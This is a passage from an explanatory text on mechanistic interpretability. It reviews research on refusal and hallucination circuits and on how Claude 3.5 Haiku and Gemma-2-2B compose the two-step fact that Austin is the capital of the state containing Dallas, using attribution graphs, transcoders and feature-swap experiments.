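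Kazei also looked for a feature specific to made-up answers in this model and found none. The false answers looked like ordinary attempts to answer, with the fact missing. Haiku, by contrast, refuses by default. Fine-tuning probably explains the difference, because Haiku also guesses when it gets the Batkin prompt as bare text. A model trained less on admitting ignorance may have no default refusal for familiarity to suppress.

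Another result from Kazei affects how all of these interventions should be interpreted. Pushing Qwen's internal state toward refusal made every response start with the opening words of a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the internal state produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the opposite way turned most refusals into false answers and left the correct answers intact. The direction apparently controls how the response begins and has little to do with whether the model has the fact. An experiment that only checks the first word, or uses a prompt that calls for a one-word answer, like the Jordan prompt, cannot distinguish an effect on the opening words from an effect on recall.

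Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's inclination to answer as

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{c^*}$ is the highest logit among tokens that begin an actual answer, and $z_{a^*}$ is the highest among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance. A positive value means that the model leans towards answering. Without any steering, the sign of this margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases, so the first token is a much better guide to normal behaviour than it was to Kazei's steered responses.

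On average, the margin was lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of attention heads and MLP layers, typically about 5% of the total. Components in earlier layers increased the tendency to answer, and those in later layers reduced it, often by too little to change the outcome. Refusal is therefore a late correction in these models, whereas in Haiku it is on by default and recognition has to turn it off.

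The comparison with Haiku is inexact. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information, and they did not single out unfamiliar names. They also sorted components by how differently each behaved on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component labelled as promoting abstention need not push towards refusal overall. Still, both studies describe a model that contains a signal against answering but answers anyway. Lindsey and colleagues identify what suppressed that signal in the Karpathy example, whereas Nguyen and colleagues find it active but outweighed.

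## Dallas, Texas, Austin: a two-step fact in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Completing the Michael Jordan prompt takes one fact about a named person. The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" combines two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a 98% probability as the next word. Lindsey and colleagues chose this prompt as the introductory example for their study of the model. They wanted to know whether Haiku identifies Texas as an intermediate step.

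### A memorized answer or an intermediate step

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, calls a model "regurgitating" if it has memorized the completion. Such a model could output "Austin" without knowledge of how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related. Alternatively, Haiku may first retrieve Texas and then use it to reach Austin.

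To tell whether the model uses Texas features to answer this prompt, a researcher has to change something inside the model. Finding the features active would not be enough. Texts about Dallas often mention Texas, so a model might activate Texas features whenever "Dallas" appears in the prompt, without using them.

| Intervention | Prediction if Haiku memorized the answer | Prediction if Haiku goes through Texas |
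|---|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | "Austin" becomes unlikely | "Austin" becomes unlikely |
| Suppress the Texas features | "Austin" stays | "Austin" loses its main support |
| Replace Texas features with California features | "Austin" stays | "Sacramento" |

Suppressing Dallas is a weak test because both explanations need the name of the city. Replacing Texas is the strictest test. A model could also use both routes at once, and the result of replacing Texas would then depend on which route is stronger, so a failed replacement would not prove that the model never uses Texas.

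### The six groups of features

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the main features in the attribution graph into six supernodes. Three of them, "Dallas", "state" and "capital", correspond to words in the prompt. The other three are "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

The "capital" group includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Others are more general. One is active on "capitals", on later words in questions about state capitals, and on the Chinese term for a provincial capital in a question about Guangdong. Another responds to phrases meaning "capital" in several languages, including Turkish and Hindi. These features represent slightly different things, but they all seem to have the same function on this prompt.

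The "Texas" group is similarly mixed. Each feature responds to a different kind of text about Texas, and one is active on passages about the state's law and government. The connection to law probably has little to do with why that feature helps here, although it could matter on another prompt. Lindsey and colleagues left out features that were specific to Dallas or Austin. This matters for the later experiments because a "Texas" group that contained Austin features would affect the answer even if the model didn't use the state to reach it.

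The "say a capital" features push the model to output a capital. One raises the probability of various US state capitals. Another mostly promotes national capitals, even though it responds most strongly to lists of US states with their capitals. A third promotes seemingly unrelated tokens, but the researchers included it in this group because it is often active just before a national capital such as Paris, Warsaw or Canberra.

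They made the opposite choice for one of the "say Austin" features. It is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, so a label based on that text would put it near the "Texas" group. But its strongest direct effect on the output is to promote "Austin", and they grouped it by that effect. The boundary between "Texas" and "say Austin" is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

The simplified graph has these connections:

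| Source | Target |
|---|---|
| "Dallas", with some input from "state" | "Texas" |
| "capital" | "say a capital" |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" | "say Austin" |
| "Texas" and "say a capital" | the output "Austin", directly |
| "say Austin" | the output "Austin" |
| "Dallas" | "say Austin", directly |

Each connection summarizes many edges between individual features. According to Ameisen and colleagues, its strength is an average over the features in the target group. Features that get most of their input from within their own group count for less, because they show little about what activates the group from outside. Lindsey and colleagues drew arrows only for strong connections, so a missing arrow doesn't mean there is no effect.

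The second half of this circuit closely resembles the one for Michael Jordan, where features for Jordan and for "say a sport" both made "basketball" more likely. Here, features for "Texas" and "say a capital" both make "Austin" more likely. Unlike Jordan, Texas isn't named in the prompt, so the model has to produce it in the first step. The second step then looks much like ordinary recall of one fact.

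Lindsey and colleagues noticed a late-layer feature in the graph that is active when the correct answer, "Austin", is the likely next token, and that lowers that token's probability. They found an equivalent for "rabbit" in a study of rhyming poems, and similar features seem to be common. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of the exact role and don't know why the features are prominent only in late layers.

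### The shortcut path from Dallas to "say Austin"

The direct connection from "Dallas" to "say Austin" bypasses the "Texas" features and pushes in the same direction as the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues compare this arrangement to a "coherent feedforward loop", a pattern common in biological networks. In this pattern, one part affects another both directly and through an intermediary, and the two effects have the same sign. The same pattern appears later in the circuit, where "Texas" raises the output "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin".

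This shortcut starts at the city and does not depend on the word "capital", unlike a memorized answer to the whole question. If it reflects a general association between two large Texan cities, it would also favour "Austin" on a prompt that asks for something else about Dallas. Such an association would not encode which city is the capital, so the model would still need the "say a capital" features to select Austin over Houston.

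The shortcut may also be partly an artefact of the cross-layer transcoder, which can collapse several steps into one, as it did with the Copenhagen features. If Haiku's middle layers compute something about Texas, and the transcoder has learned to reproduce part of their output from an early Dallas feature, the graph would show a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" even though Haiku's own computation went through Texas. This can't be ruled out from the graph alone, so the Dallas–Austin edge is good evidence for a shortcut in the replacement model but weaker evidence for one in Haiku.

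### Suppressing one group at a time

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself by setting them to −2 times their original activations. They then measured the other groups and the output.

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model's most likely completions became "Albany" (34%) and "Sacramento" (33%) instead of "Austin". It still tended to name a state capital but had lost the information about which state.

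This is what the graph predicts, since "capital" activates "say a capital" without "Dallas". Similarly, removing the Jordan features would leave a model that still tends to name a sport. The result is also evidence against a strict version of the memorization hypothesis. If Haiku had stored the sentence as a single unit, damaging one part wouldn't necessarily leave a preference for other capitals. But the result doesn't show that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because both the two-step route and the shortcut start at "Dallas" and the intervention disrupts both.

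Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The circuit therefore has two fairly separate branches, one that identifies the state and one that determines what kind of answer the prompt calls for. They meet at "say Austin", which weakened in both experiments.

When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model's completions were no longer capitals. "Texas" was prominent among them, which makes sense if the model still represented the state but no longer promoted its capital. The result also suggests that the "Texas" features are not simply "say Austin" features under another name, because those should have kept producing "Austin" after the suppression. The Texas features apparently need the "say a capital" features to lead to the capital.

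The drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may be an automatic effect of constrained patching, so the changed completions are better evidence for the graph. Even these need some caution because of the factor of −2. Reversing the Dallas features, for example, may push the model's output away from Texas rather than just remove the information that the city is Dallas.

### Replacing Texas with another state

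Lindsey and colleagues took the replacement features from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", which Haiku completes with "Sacramento". The simplified graph for this prompt had the same form as the first. "Oakland" activated "California", which contributed to "say Sacramento".

After the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California ones, Haiku completed the Dallas prompt with "Sacramento" with 97% probability. They left the prompt and its Dallas features unchanged, and they did not insert the separate "say Sacramento" group from the Oakland graph.

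The researchers repeated the procedure with features from four other prompts. The answer to each prompt was the capital of the state, province, country or empire that contains a certain city. Each time, they suppressed the Texas features at −2.

| City in the source prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Strength | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | +2 | Sacramento | 97% |
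| Savannah | Georgia | +2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | +8 | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | +8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | +8 | Constantinople | 93% |

Atlanta is one of the less informative answers because it is both Georgia's capital and its largest city, so features that merely suggested well-known places in Georgia could have produced it. That explanation doesn't work for Sacramento, which is much smaller than Los Angeles, or for Victoria, which is smaller than Vancouver. The British Columbia features even came from a prompt about Vancouver, and the model still answered Victoria. The inserted features therefore seem to supply the region, while the "say a capital" features already active on the Dallas prompt select the capital from the places and words connected with that region.

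The three replacements that were not US states needed a strength of +8, compared with +2 for California and Georgia. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these three fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on the Dallas prompt. One plausible reason is that the prompt asks about a "state". At least one of the active "say a capital" features specifically promotes US state capitals, so it helps Sacramento and Atlanta but not Beijing. The features for China or the Byzantine Empire would then have to overcome a bias toward American cities as well as the remaining influence of Dallas. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but one could ask for the capital of the "country" that contains a city and check whether the China features then work at +2.

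Interventions at +8 are also less realistic, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they choose such strengths largely by trial and error. But if strength alone explained the result, the model should have produced a variety of words connected with the region. Instead, with the Byzantine features, it gave "Constantinople" a probability of 93% and "Byzantine" only 1%. The California result is easier to defend because it is both specific and obtained at a lower strength.

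These results show that Haiku uses its representation of Texas to determine the capital on this prompt, which rules out the idea that it only memorized the answer and that its Texas features have no effect.

Other evidence suggests that this result extends beyond one prompt and beyond transcoders. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated procedure that found a group of features for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 similar questions, though finding such a group doesn't show that the model uses it. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) changed the open model Gemma-3-4B-it's answer to the Dallas prompt from "Austin" to "Sacramento" without using a transcoder, by swapping the direction for Texas with the one for California in the residual stream at the word "Dallas". In their wider set of two-step questions, the state or country was also readable at the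 final position, but the model did not use it there, which confirms that a representation can be active without being used.

### How much the shortcut could contribute

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning coexists with shortcut reasoning in Haiku, but none of their interventions measures how much of the answer comes from each. Their conclusion is more cautious than Anthropic's summary, which says that Haiku combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response".

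A simplified model shows why the replacement experiment can't provide this number. Suppose that the lead of "Austin" over "Sacramento", measured in logits, is the sum of a contribution $t$ from the Texas features and a contribution $d$ from the shortcut. The "say a capital" features raise both cities equally, so they cancel out. The replacement multiplies $t$ by −2 and adds $2c$ to "Sacramento", where $c$ is what the California features contribute at a strength of 1. The lead changes as follows:

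$$t + d \;\longrightarrow\; d - 2t - 2c$$

"Sacramento" wins if $d$ is smaller than $2t + 2c$. If the Texas and California features are equally effective, so that $c = t$, this means that the shortcut can contribute up to four times as much as the Texas features without preventing the swap. Here are two invented cases in which "Austin" starts with the same lead:

| | Texas features, $t$ | Shortcut, $d$ | Lead of "Austin" before | Lead of "Austin" after |
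|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly two-step | 5 | 1 | 6 | −19 |
| Mostly shortcut | 2 | 4 | 6 | −4 |

In the second case, the shortcut supplies two-thirds of the original lead. After the replacement, "Sacramento" is still about 55 times as likely as "Austin", since $e^4$ is about 55. A 97% probability for "Sacramento" would be unsurprising in either case.

Setting the Texas features to zero, instead of reversing them, would isolate the shortcut only if the features capture everything that Texas contributes. The remaining lead would then be $d$, which is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. But Ameisen and colleagues believe that their features usually capture only part of a mechanism. Suppose Texas contributes 5 and the shortcut 1, but the transcoder's Texas features account for only 2 of the 5. Setting them to zero would leave a lead of 4, and a researcher who took all of it for the shortcut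 would wrongly conclude that the shortcut provides most of the answer.

A more direct experiment would suppress the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal values. Any fall in the lead of "Austin" would then come from routes that bypass the known Texas features. These include the shortcut and any information about Texas that the transcoder missed, so the result would be an upper limit on the shortcut's contribution. The researcher would have to reduce the Dallas features to zero, because reversing them would exaggerate the effect. Outside researchers can't run this test on Haiku, since Anthropic has not released the model's weights, but they can run it on an open model.

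## The two-step circuit in Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B, Google's small open model, has about 2 billion parameters in 26 layers. Anyone can download its weights, trace the Dallas prompt and change features inside the model. They can also test whether the route through Texas is specific to one company's model.

### Open tools and transcoders

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library for building attribution graphs and testing them by changing feature values. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as research fellows at the company. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, added it to that website so people can make graphs in a browser.

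The library starts from the smallest set of most likely next tokens that covers 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and traces their inputs back to the prompt. Hanna and colleagues kept its memory use low enough for Gemma-2-2B to run on a free cloud GPU. The URL of a saved graph records which features the annotator selected and how they grouped them, so other researchers can load the same groups and intervene on them.

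circuit-tracer does not train transcoders, so each model needs a set that somebody has already trained. The first Gemma graphs used Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind released in 2024. Its per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 features in each layer. Hanna and colleagues later trained two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for the same model, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features. The smaller CLT has about as many features as the whole per-layer set (26 × 16,384 = 425,984). A comparison between those two would therefore not be distorted by a difference in the number of features, although the CLT has many more parameters.

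As of May 2026, Hanna and colleagues list transcoders for these models:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B | Yes | 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | Yes | 524,000 features |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | Yes | No |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | No | Yes |

The browser version covers less. Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen-3 4B in August 2025, but it offers interventions only for Gemma-2-2B.

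### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Neuronpedia hosts a public graph of Gemma's computation on the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The annotator selected 22 features and put 19 of them into five named groups. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 25.

| Group | Active at the word | Layers of its features |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| "state" | "state" | 0, 6 |
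| "Texas" | "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| "say a capital city" | "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |
| "preposition followed by place name" | "is" | 18, 19 |

The other three features are active at "is", the position where the model has to answer, in layers 18, 20 and 23. The layer 20 feature also belongs to the "Texas" group, so it is active at "Dallas" as well.

Four of these groups have a counterpart in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Texas" and "say a capital". In Gemma, the first Texas feature in the diagram is active at layer 4, well before most of the features that promote a capital.

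Haiku's diagram also had "Dallas" and "say Austin" groups, which this one lacks, but Gemma may still have such features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) traced nearly the same prompt and found a feature that fires on "Dallas" and on local names such as the Dallas Morning News. The annotator of the public graph either left this feature out or used a graph in which it mattered less.

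Hanna and colleagues write that they analysed the prompt with the 2.5-million-feature CLT, but the graph they link to uses the Gemma Scope per-layer transcoders, according to its Neuronpedia page. Like the chain of Copenhagen features in 18L, the six Texas features may therefore be one piece of information written several times, rather than six steps of reasoning.

### Replacing Texas with California

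Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap from the Haiku study, again using California features from the Oakland prompt. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. They used constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, late enough in the model for all the changed features to have an effect.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" | 44.1% | 8.7% |
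| "Sacramento" | below 3.6% | 30.3% |
| "San" | below 3.6% | 11.2% |
| "not" | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| "the" | 5.3% | 4.1% |

The answer changed to the capital of the inserted state, as it did in Haiku. "San" probably rose because it begins the names of Californian cities such as San Francisco and San Diego. It also begins San Antonio, but reversing the Texas features should have made that city less likely. "Not" and "the" hardly changed, which suggests that the intervention changed the place the model represented and caused little general disruption.

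The effect is weaker than in Haiku, where "Sacramento" reached 97%. Gemma's initial probability for "Austin" was also lower, at 44% compared with Haiku's 98%. The odds still shifted by a factor of more than 40. "Austin" was at least 12 times as likely as "Sacramento" before the intervention, and "Sacramento" was 3.5 times as likely as "Austin" after it. The intervention strengths of −4 and 10 are not directly comparable with Haiku's −2 and +2 because the features come from different transcoders.

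These probabilities may be for a variant of the prompt. The chart that reports them gives the prompt as "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", while the text describes the usual wording.

Neuronpedia's developer, Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, demonstrated three more interventions on the browser version of the graph:

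- Suppressing the "capital" group made Gemma answer "Texas".
- Suppressing the "Texas" group made it answer "Albany", the capital of New York.
- Adding a California feature that was not in the graph made it answer "Sacramento".

The first two results show the same separation as in Haiku. Gemma still has the state without the request for a capital, and it still names a capital when the state is missing. Haiku also answered Albany when the researchers suppressed its Dallas features. Lin gives no probabilities and calls the results strong evidence for the circuit, but not proof.

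### One hundred questions about capitals

Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours, which is the main reason so much of the evidence comes from a few prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu automated this work with another language model, GPT-5 mini. They prompted it for a short description of each feature, giving it five text snippets that activate the feature and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses.

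GPT-5 mini then sorted the descriptions into groups. It proposed groups for the 50 most influential features, assigned any remaining features to them in batches, then merged duplicates and dropped groups unrelated to the prompt. Its instructions were to keep features for a concept, such as "California", separate from output features that promote the concept's name, such as "say California". A graph for one capital question cost about five cents.

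The Dallas prompt shows why a final clean-up is needed. One active feature responds to "capital" in the financial sense, as in "raising capital". Another fires on the names of states and promotes the word "governor", which is irrelevant to the question. Similarly, the subject heads added "basketball" when the prompt was about Michael Jordan's country.

Patel and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 questions of the form "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is" or "The capital of the country containing Munich is". The intermediate step was a US state in fifty questions, one for each state, and another country in the other fifty. They used Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders and pruned the graphs heavily, keeping the nodes that held 40% of the influence. This usually left 40 to 80 features, with 42 in the Dallas graph.

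| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| The procedure found a group for the intermediate entity | 97 |
| Features for it were in the graph, but the procedure did not group them | 2 |
| No such features were in the pruned graph | 1 |

A program first searched the group labels for the name of the state or country, and the researchers then corrected its mistakes by hand. For example, the program missed the match between "Portuguese" and "Portugal".

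This is a stronger result than finding Texas features active somewhere in the model, because the features had to be among the most influential on the prompt to survive such heavy pruning. But influence is measured without regard to sign, so some of them could push against the right answer. It also describes the local replacement model rather than Gemma itself.

Patel and colleagues therefore changed the groups inside the model. Setting the intermediate features to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling them raised it. Both effects appeared whether or not Gemma had answered the question correctly. The researchers plot the results for each prompt but give no average, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

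If doubling the features for a state makes its capital more likely on prompts the model answered wrongly, then the model had already retrieved something useful about the state and probably failed at a later step. The link from the state to its capital may have been too weak, or another city may have had more support. The result doesn't show how often doubling corrected the answer.

### What a label can establish

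A label can describe a group accurately without explaining the computation. For example, earlier circuit studies had found that models add with two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. But when Patel and colleagues applied their procedure to about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 groups that GPT-5 mini produced had a name that referred to any mechanism of arithmetic. Most were named for digits or for the plus sign.

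These uninformative groups nonetheless scored well on tests of interpretability. In one test, a language model received a description of a group and had to pick which of ten candidate features belonged to it. It succeeded 87% of the time on the arithmetic graphs, compared with 10% by chance. Such a test can show that the features in a group belong together, but not that the group has any effect or that the important groups are all present.

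Even the test with zero and double strength does not rule out other explanations. If the Texas features were just a loose collection of associations with Austin, removing them would still lower "Austin" and doubling them would still raise it. A swap would be a better test, but Patel and colleagues did not run swaps on their 100 questions. Their study therefore shows that useful intermediate features are common, but the evidence that these features select the capital comes from elsewhere.

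### Transcoder features compared with neurons

Patel and colleagues also ran the procedure on Gemma's own MLP neurons, using a neuron-tracing tool from Arora and colleagues. This tests whether the intermediate entity is easy to see without a transcoder.

A neuron may respond to different things when its activation is positive and when it is negative, so the researchers described the two cases separately and used the description that matched the activation's sign on the prompt. They collected example snippets from the same kind of text as Gemma Scope's and gave them to the same language model. They kept up to 150 neurons per graph because they expected to discard many.

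| | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Average number in a graph | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Average number placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

The procedure could place about three in five transcoder features, but only about one in five neurons. On a question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont, and on a question about Wilmington, Delaware, only the transcoder graph had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. Patel and colleagues don't report how often the intermediate entity was missing from the neuron graphs overall, so the rate can't be compared with the 97 out of 100.

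Gemma's neurons may still carry information about Vermont despite the missing Vermont group. If the MLP layers write that information, the neurons must carry it, since they produce all of an MLP layer's output. Because of superposition, a procedure that describes neurons one at a time could miss a concept that is clear in their combined output.

### Grouping features by their responses to test prompts

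Most feature labels are based on snippets from a large collection of text, and these may have little to do with the prompt under study. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, instead grouped features by how they respond to a few short prompts related to the original. He and Gonçalo Paulo expanded the study in 2026, using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B and the 2.5-million-feature CLT.

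A language model writes the test prompts, which the paper calls probes. For a question about Wilmington, they included "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The researchers record each feature's activation on every word and sort the features with fixed rules:

- A feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the probes is a detector for that word.
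- A feature that peaks on words such as "is", in layer 7 or higher, is usually an output feature. It takes its name from a nearby content word, such as the one that follows "is".
- A feature that is active across much of a sentence represents a relationship, such as being the capital of a place.
- Most of the remaining features represent a broader concept, which may appear in several different words.

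The rule for relationships uses the sparsity ratio

$$\frac{\text{peak activation} - \text{mean activation}}{\text{peak activation}}$$

and takes the median over the probes. A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 2 has a ratio of 0.8, so its activity is concentrated on a few words. With the same peak and a mean of 7, the ratio is 0.3. The rules treat anything below 0.45 as a relationship, unless an earlier rule already applies.

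In the first version of the study, the groups preserved much of the Dallas graph. The full graph had a replacement score of 0.72 and a completeness score of 0.90. When only the grouped features counted, the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.83. A replacement score of 0.57 means that about 43% of the influence passed at some point through an error node or a feature outside the groups.

### Swapping states

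Birardi and Paulo used the groups to redirect answers from each of the 50 US states to each of the others, for a total of 2,450 swaps. In each swap, they multiplied features from the original question by −2 and those from the target question by 20. Attention was free to change, unlike in constrained patching. They counted a swap as successful if the target capital, or a recognizable part of it, appeared in the next ten tokens.

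They tried the city, state and capital features separately and together:

| Features swapped | Hits |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |

Swapping only the state features is the closest match to the Haiku test. It worked in about a quarter of cases, far more often than swapping randomly chosen features. The paper gives the random rate before any tuning as 4.6% in one table and 0.2% in another. The best fixed combination is less informative about the two-step route because it includes features for the answer itself. If we insert features for "Sacramento" and the model outputs "Sacramento", it may not have retrieved the capital of California.

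For the paper's headline figure on this test, 72.8%, Birardi and Paulo took the best result for each pair of states from all the combinations of groups and, if necessary, a search over different strengths. The figure shows that a successful swap usually exists, but not that any single combination and strength works that often. Random features with a similar choice of strengths and three attempts reached only 0.7%, so selection alone doesn't explain the result.

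A strength of 20 was often too high. Successful swaps from the search mostly used strengths near 2.4 or 6.9. Swapping Indiana for Arkansas at 20 made the model produce a meaningless fragment, but at 5 it produced "Little Rock". The same state features could therefore probably score higher than 24.1% with a strength suited to each pair.

The low success rate for city swaps is harder to fit into a simple chain from city to state to capital. If a city's features activate those for its state, inserting a new city's features should change the capital too. That worked in only one case in twelve, and adding city features to the state and capital features reduced the number of successful swaps. Birardi and Paulo explain this by proposing that city features represent the input, while state and capital features help produce the answer. Inserting features too strongly may also contribute. Some swaps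 to Oklahoma, whose question mentioned Tulsa, made the model output "Tulsa" at a strength of 20 but "Oklahoma City" at 5.

The study also shows that removing the original answer is weak evidence that an intervention targeted the right features. The labelled swaps removed it in 92.8% of cases, and interventions on random features removed it in 83.4%, though the random ones almost never produced the new capital.

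Birardi and Paulo used the public Dallas graph to directly compare human and automatic labels. For each of the 49 other states, they tried to make the model answer "Austin" using different sets of features from the Dallas prompt.

| Features inserted | States redirected to "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| The 22 features chosen by a person | 38 of 49 |
| The 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 |
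| The same 22 features with their labels shuffled | 0 of 49 |

The human selection needed only about 4 features per attempt, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. Shuffling the labels had such a large effect because the labels determine which features the researchers insert together. Choosing features for their high influence did not work as well as choosing features with the right meaning. The human and automatic sets may not come from the same transcoder, however, because the public graph uses per-layer transcoders, while Birardi and Paulo describe their own features as cross-layer.

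### Features shared between prompts

The graphs for different states share many features, especially in early layers. Birardi and Paulo measured this with Jaccard overlap, the number of features that two graphs share divided by the number that appear in either one. The average over all 1,225 pairs of states was 0.47, falling from 0.54 in early layers to 0.44 in middle layers and 0.29 in late layers.

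The Dallas and Oakland graphs are more alike than most. They share 148 features, while 55 appear only for Dallas and 62 only for Oakland, an overlap of 148/265, or 0.56. Of the shared features, 119 have the same group label in both graphs, and these account for about half of the influence in each. Most of that influence is in layers 0 to 5. These early features probably process what the two prompts have in common, such as the words "capital" and "state", and so can be the same for every city.

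The other 29 shared features change their label. Fifteen are in a "say Austin" group for the Dallas prompt and a "say Sacramento" group for the Oakland prompt, and four change from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo consider most of these changes appropriate because the label follows the city in the prompt.

I think they are also a reason to doubt the labels. A feature that is equally active for Austin and Sacramento is unlikely to be specific to either. It may promote state capitals in general and have been named after whichever capital appeared in the probes. The features that distinguish Texas from California are more likely to appear in only one of the graphs. If a group is labelled with the intermediate entity, it is worth checking whether its features stay inactive on a question about another state.

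### Pruning and the range of prompts

The three treatments of the Dallas prompt look at very different amounts of the model:

| Graph | Transcoder | Influence kept when pruning | Features for Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public graph | Per-layer | 60% | 22, chosen by hand |
| Automatic descriptions | Per-layer | 40% | 42 |
| Probe prompts | Cross-layer | 95% of an already pruned graph | 1,182 |

A strict threshold makes a graph readable, but also makes it more likely to show mechanisms that depend on a few strong features. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin that ran through many weak features could disappear from a graph with 42 features while the Texas group stayed. For the one question in Patel and colleagues' set with no intermediate entity in its graph, Gemma may have skipped the state, or it may have used features just below the cutoff. None of these studies suppressed the Dallas features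 while holding the Texas ones fixed, so the size of any shortcut in Gemma remains unknown.

All of this work also uses one small model, in its base and instruction-tuned forms, and mostly asks about capitals. These questions are unusually convenient because every state has a familiar name and a single capital. Birardi and Paulo tried three other kinds of two-step question, and the results varied widely.

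Questions about books gave the clearest support for an intermediate entity. The model had to name the author of the book in which a character such as Holden Caulfield appears. Swapping only the book features produced the new author in 63.3% of 90 attempts, compared with 10.0% for the author features and 8.9% for the character features. Questions about paintings asked for the painter's first name, and no fixed combination of swapped features worked in more than 6.7% of attempts. First names such as "Claude" have many other associations, and the painting graphs had the highest share of error nodes, at 17%.

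Questions about company founders had an intermediate success rate. Swapping the company features alone worked in 9.1% of cases, and adding the founder features raised this to 34.1%. In one failed attempt, the researchers tried to redirect a question about Windows to Oculus, the virtual-reality company that Palmer Luckey founded. The features labeled as the intermediate entity, Oculus, made "Rift", the name of the company's headset, the most likely next word, while the probability of "Palmer" stayed near zero. These features represented the product rather than the company.

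## How the two lookups are joined

The Haiku experiments test whether the model first finds the state and then uses it to look up the capital, or has memorized the answer to the whole question. A third possibility is that "Dallas" activates a loose set of Texan places and "capital" activates capitals, so the model answers Austin because it belongs to both groups, without ever identifying the state.

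| | Serial chain | Two signals that meet | Memorized pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route in the graph | "Dallas" → "Texas" → "Austin" | "Dallas" → "Austin" and "capital" → "Austin" | A feature for the whole question → "Austin" |
| Replace Texas with California | "Sacramento" | Little change | Little change |
| Suppress "capital" | Texas, or something else about it | Another place connected with Dallas | The answer breaks down |

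Suppressing "capital" is a poor way to tell the first two apart, because Texas is a place connected with Dallas. Replacing the state works much better, and in both Haiku and Gemma it produced "Sacramento".

That result supports a chain from Dallas to Texas. The second step looks more like two signals combining, because "Texas" and "say a capital" each have their own edge to "say Austin" in the diagram by Lindsey and colleagues. The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas", so it mixes all three structures.

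Two signals that meet can still amount to a lookup if neither has much effect alone. Suppose "Texas" adds 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature and "say a capital" adds 2. If the feature's threshold is 4, it stays silent for either signal alone and has an activation of 5 for both. If the threshold is 1, the activations are 3, 2 and 5, and the signals simply add up. The difference shows in the interaction

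$$I = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{Texas only}} - z_{\text{capital only}} + z_{\text{neither}}$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation. $I$ is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the groups one at a time and reversed their signs, whereas this calculation needs runs with each group at zero and with both at zero.

Capitals are an easy case for simple addition because a state like Texas has only one. If the question is where somebody's spouse was born, a general "say a city" signal also supports the cities where the spouse lived and died. The model then needs something that picks out the birthplace.

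### The depth constraint

The steps of a serial chain have to occur in order through the model's layers, because a transformer runs its layers once per token and a later layer cannot send anything back to an earlier one. Reading from other positions does not avoid this limit, since attention at layer 12 gets an earlier token's residual stream as it stands at layer 12. If the model computes "Texas" in layer 14, no position can use it before layer 15.

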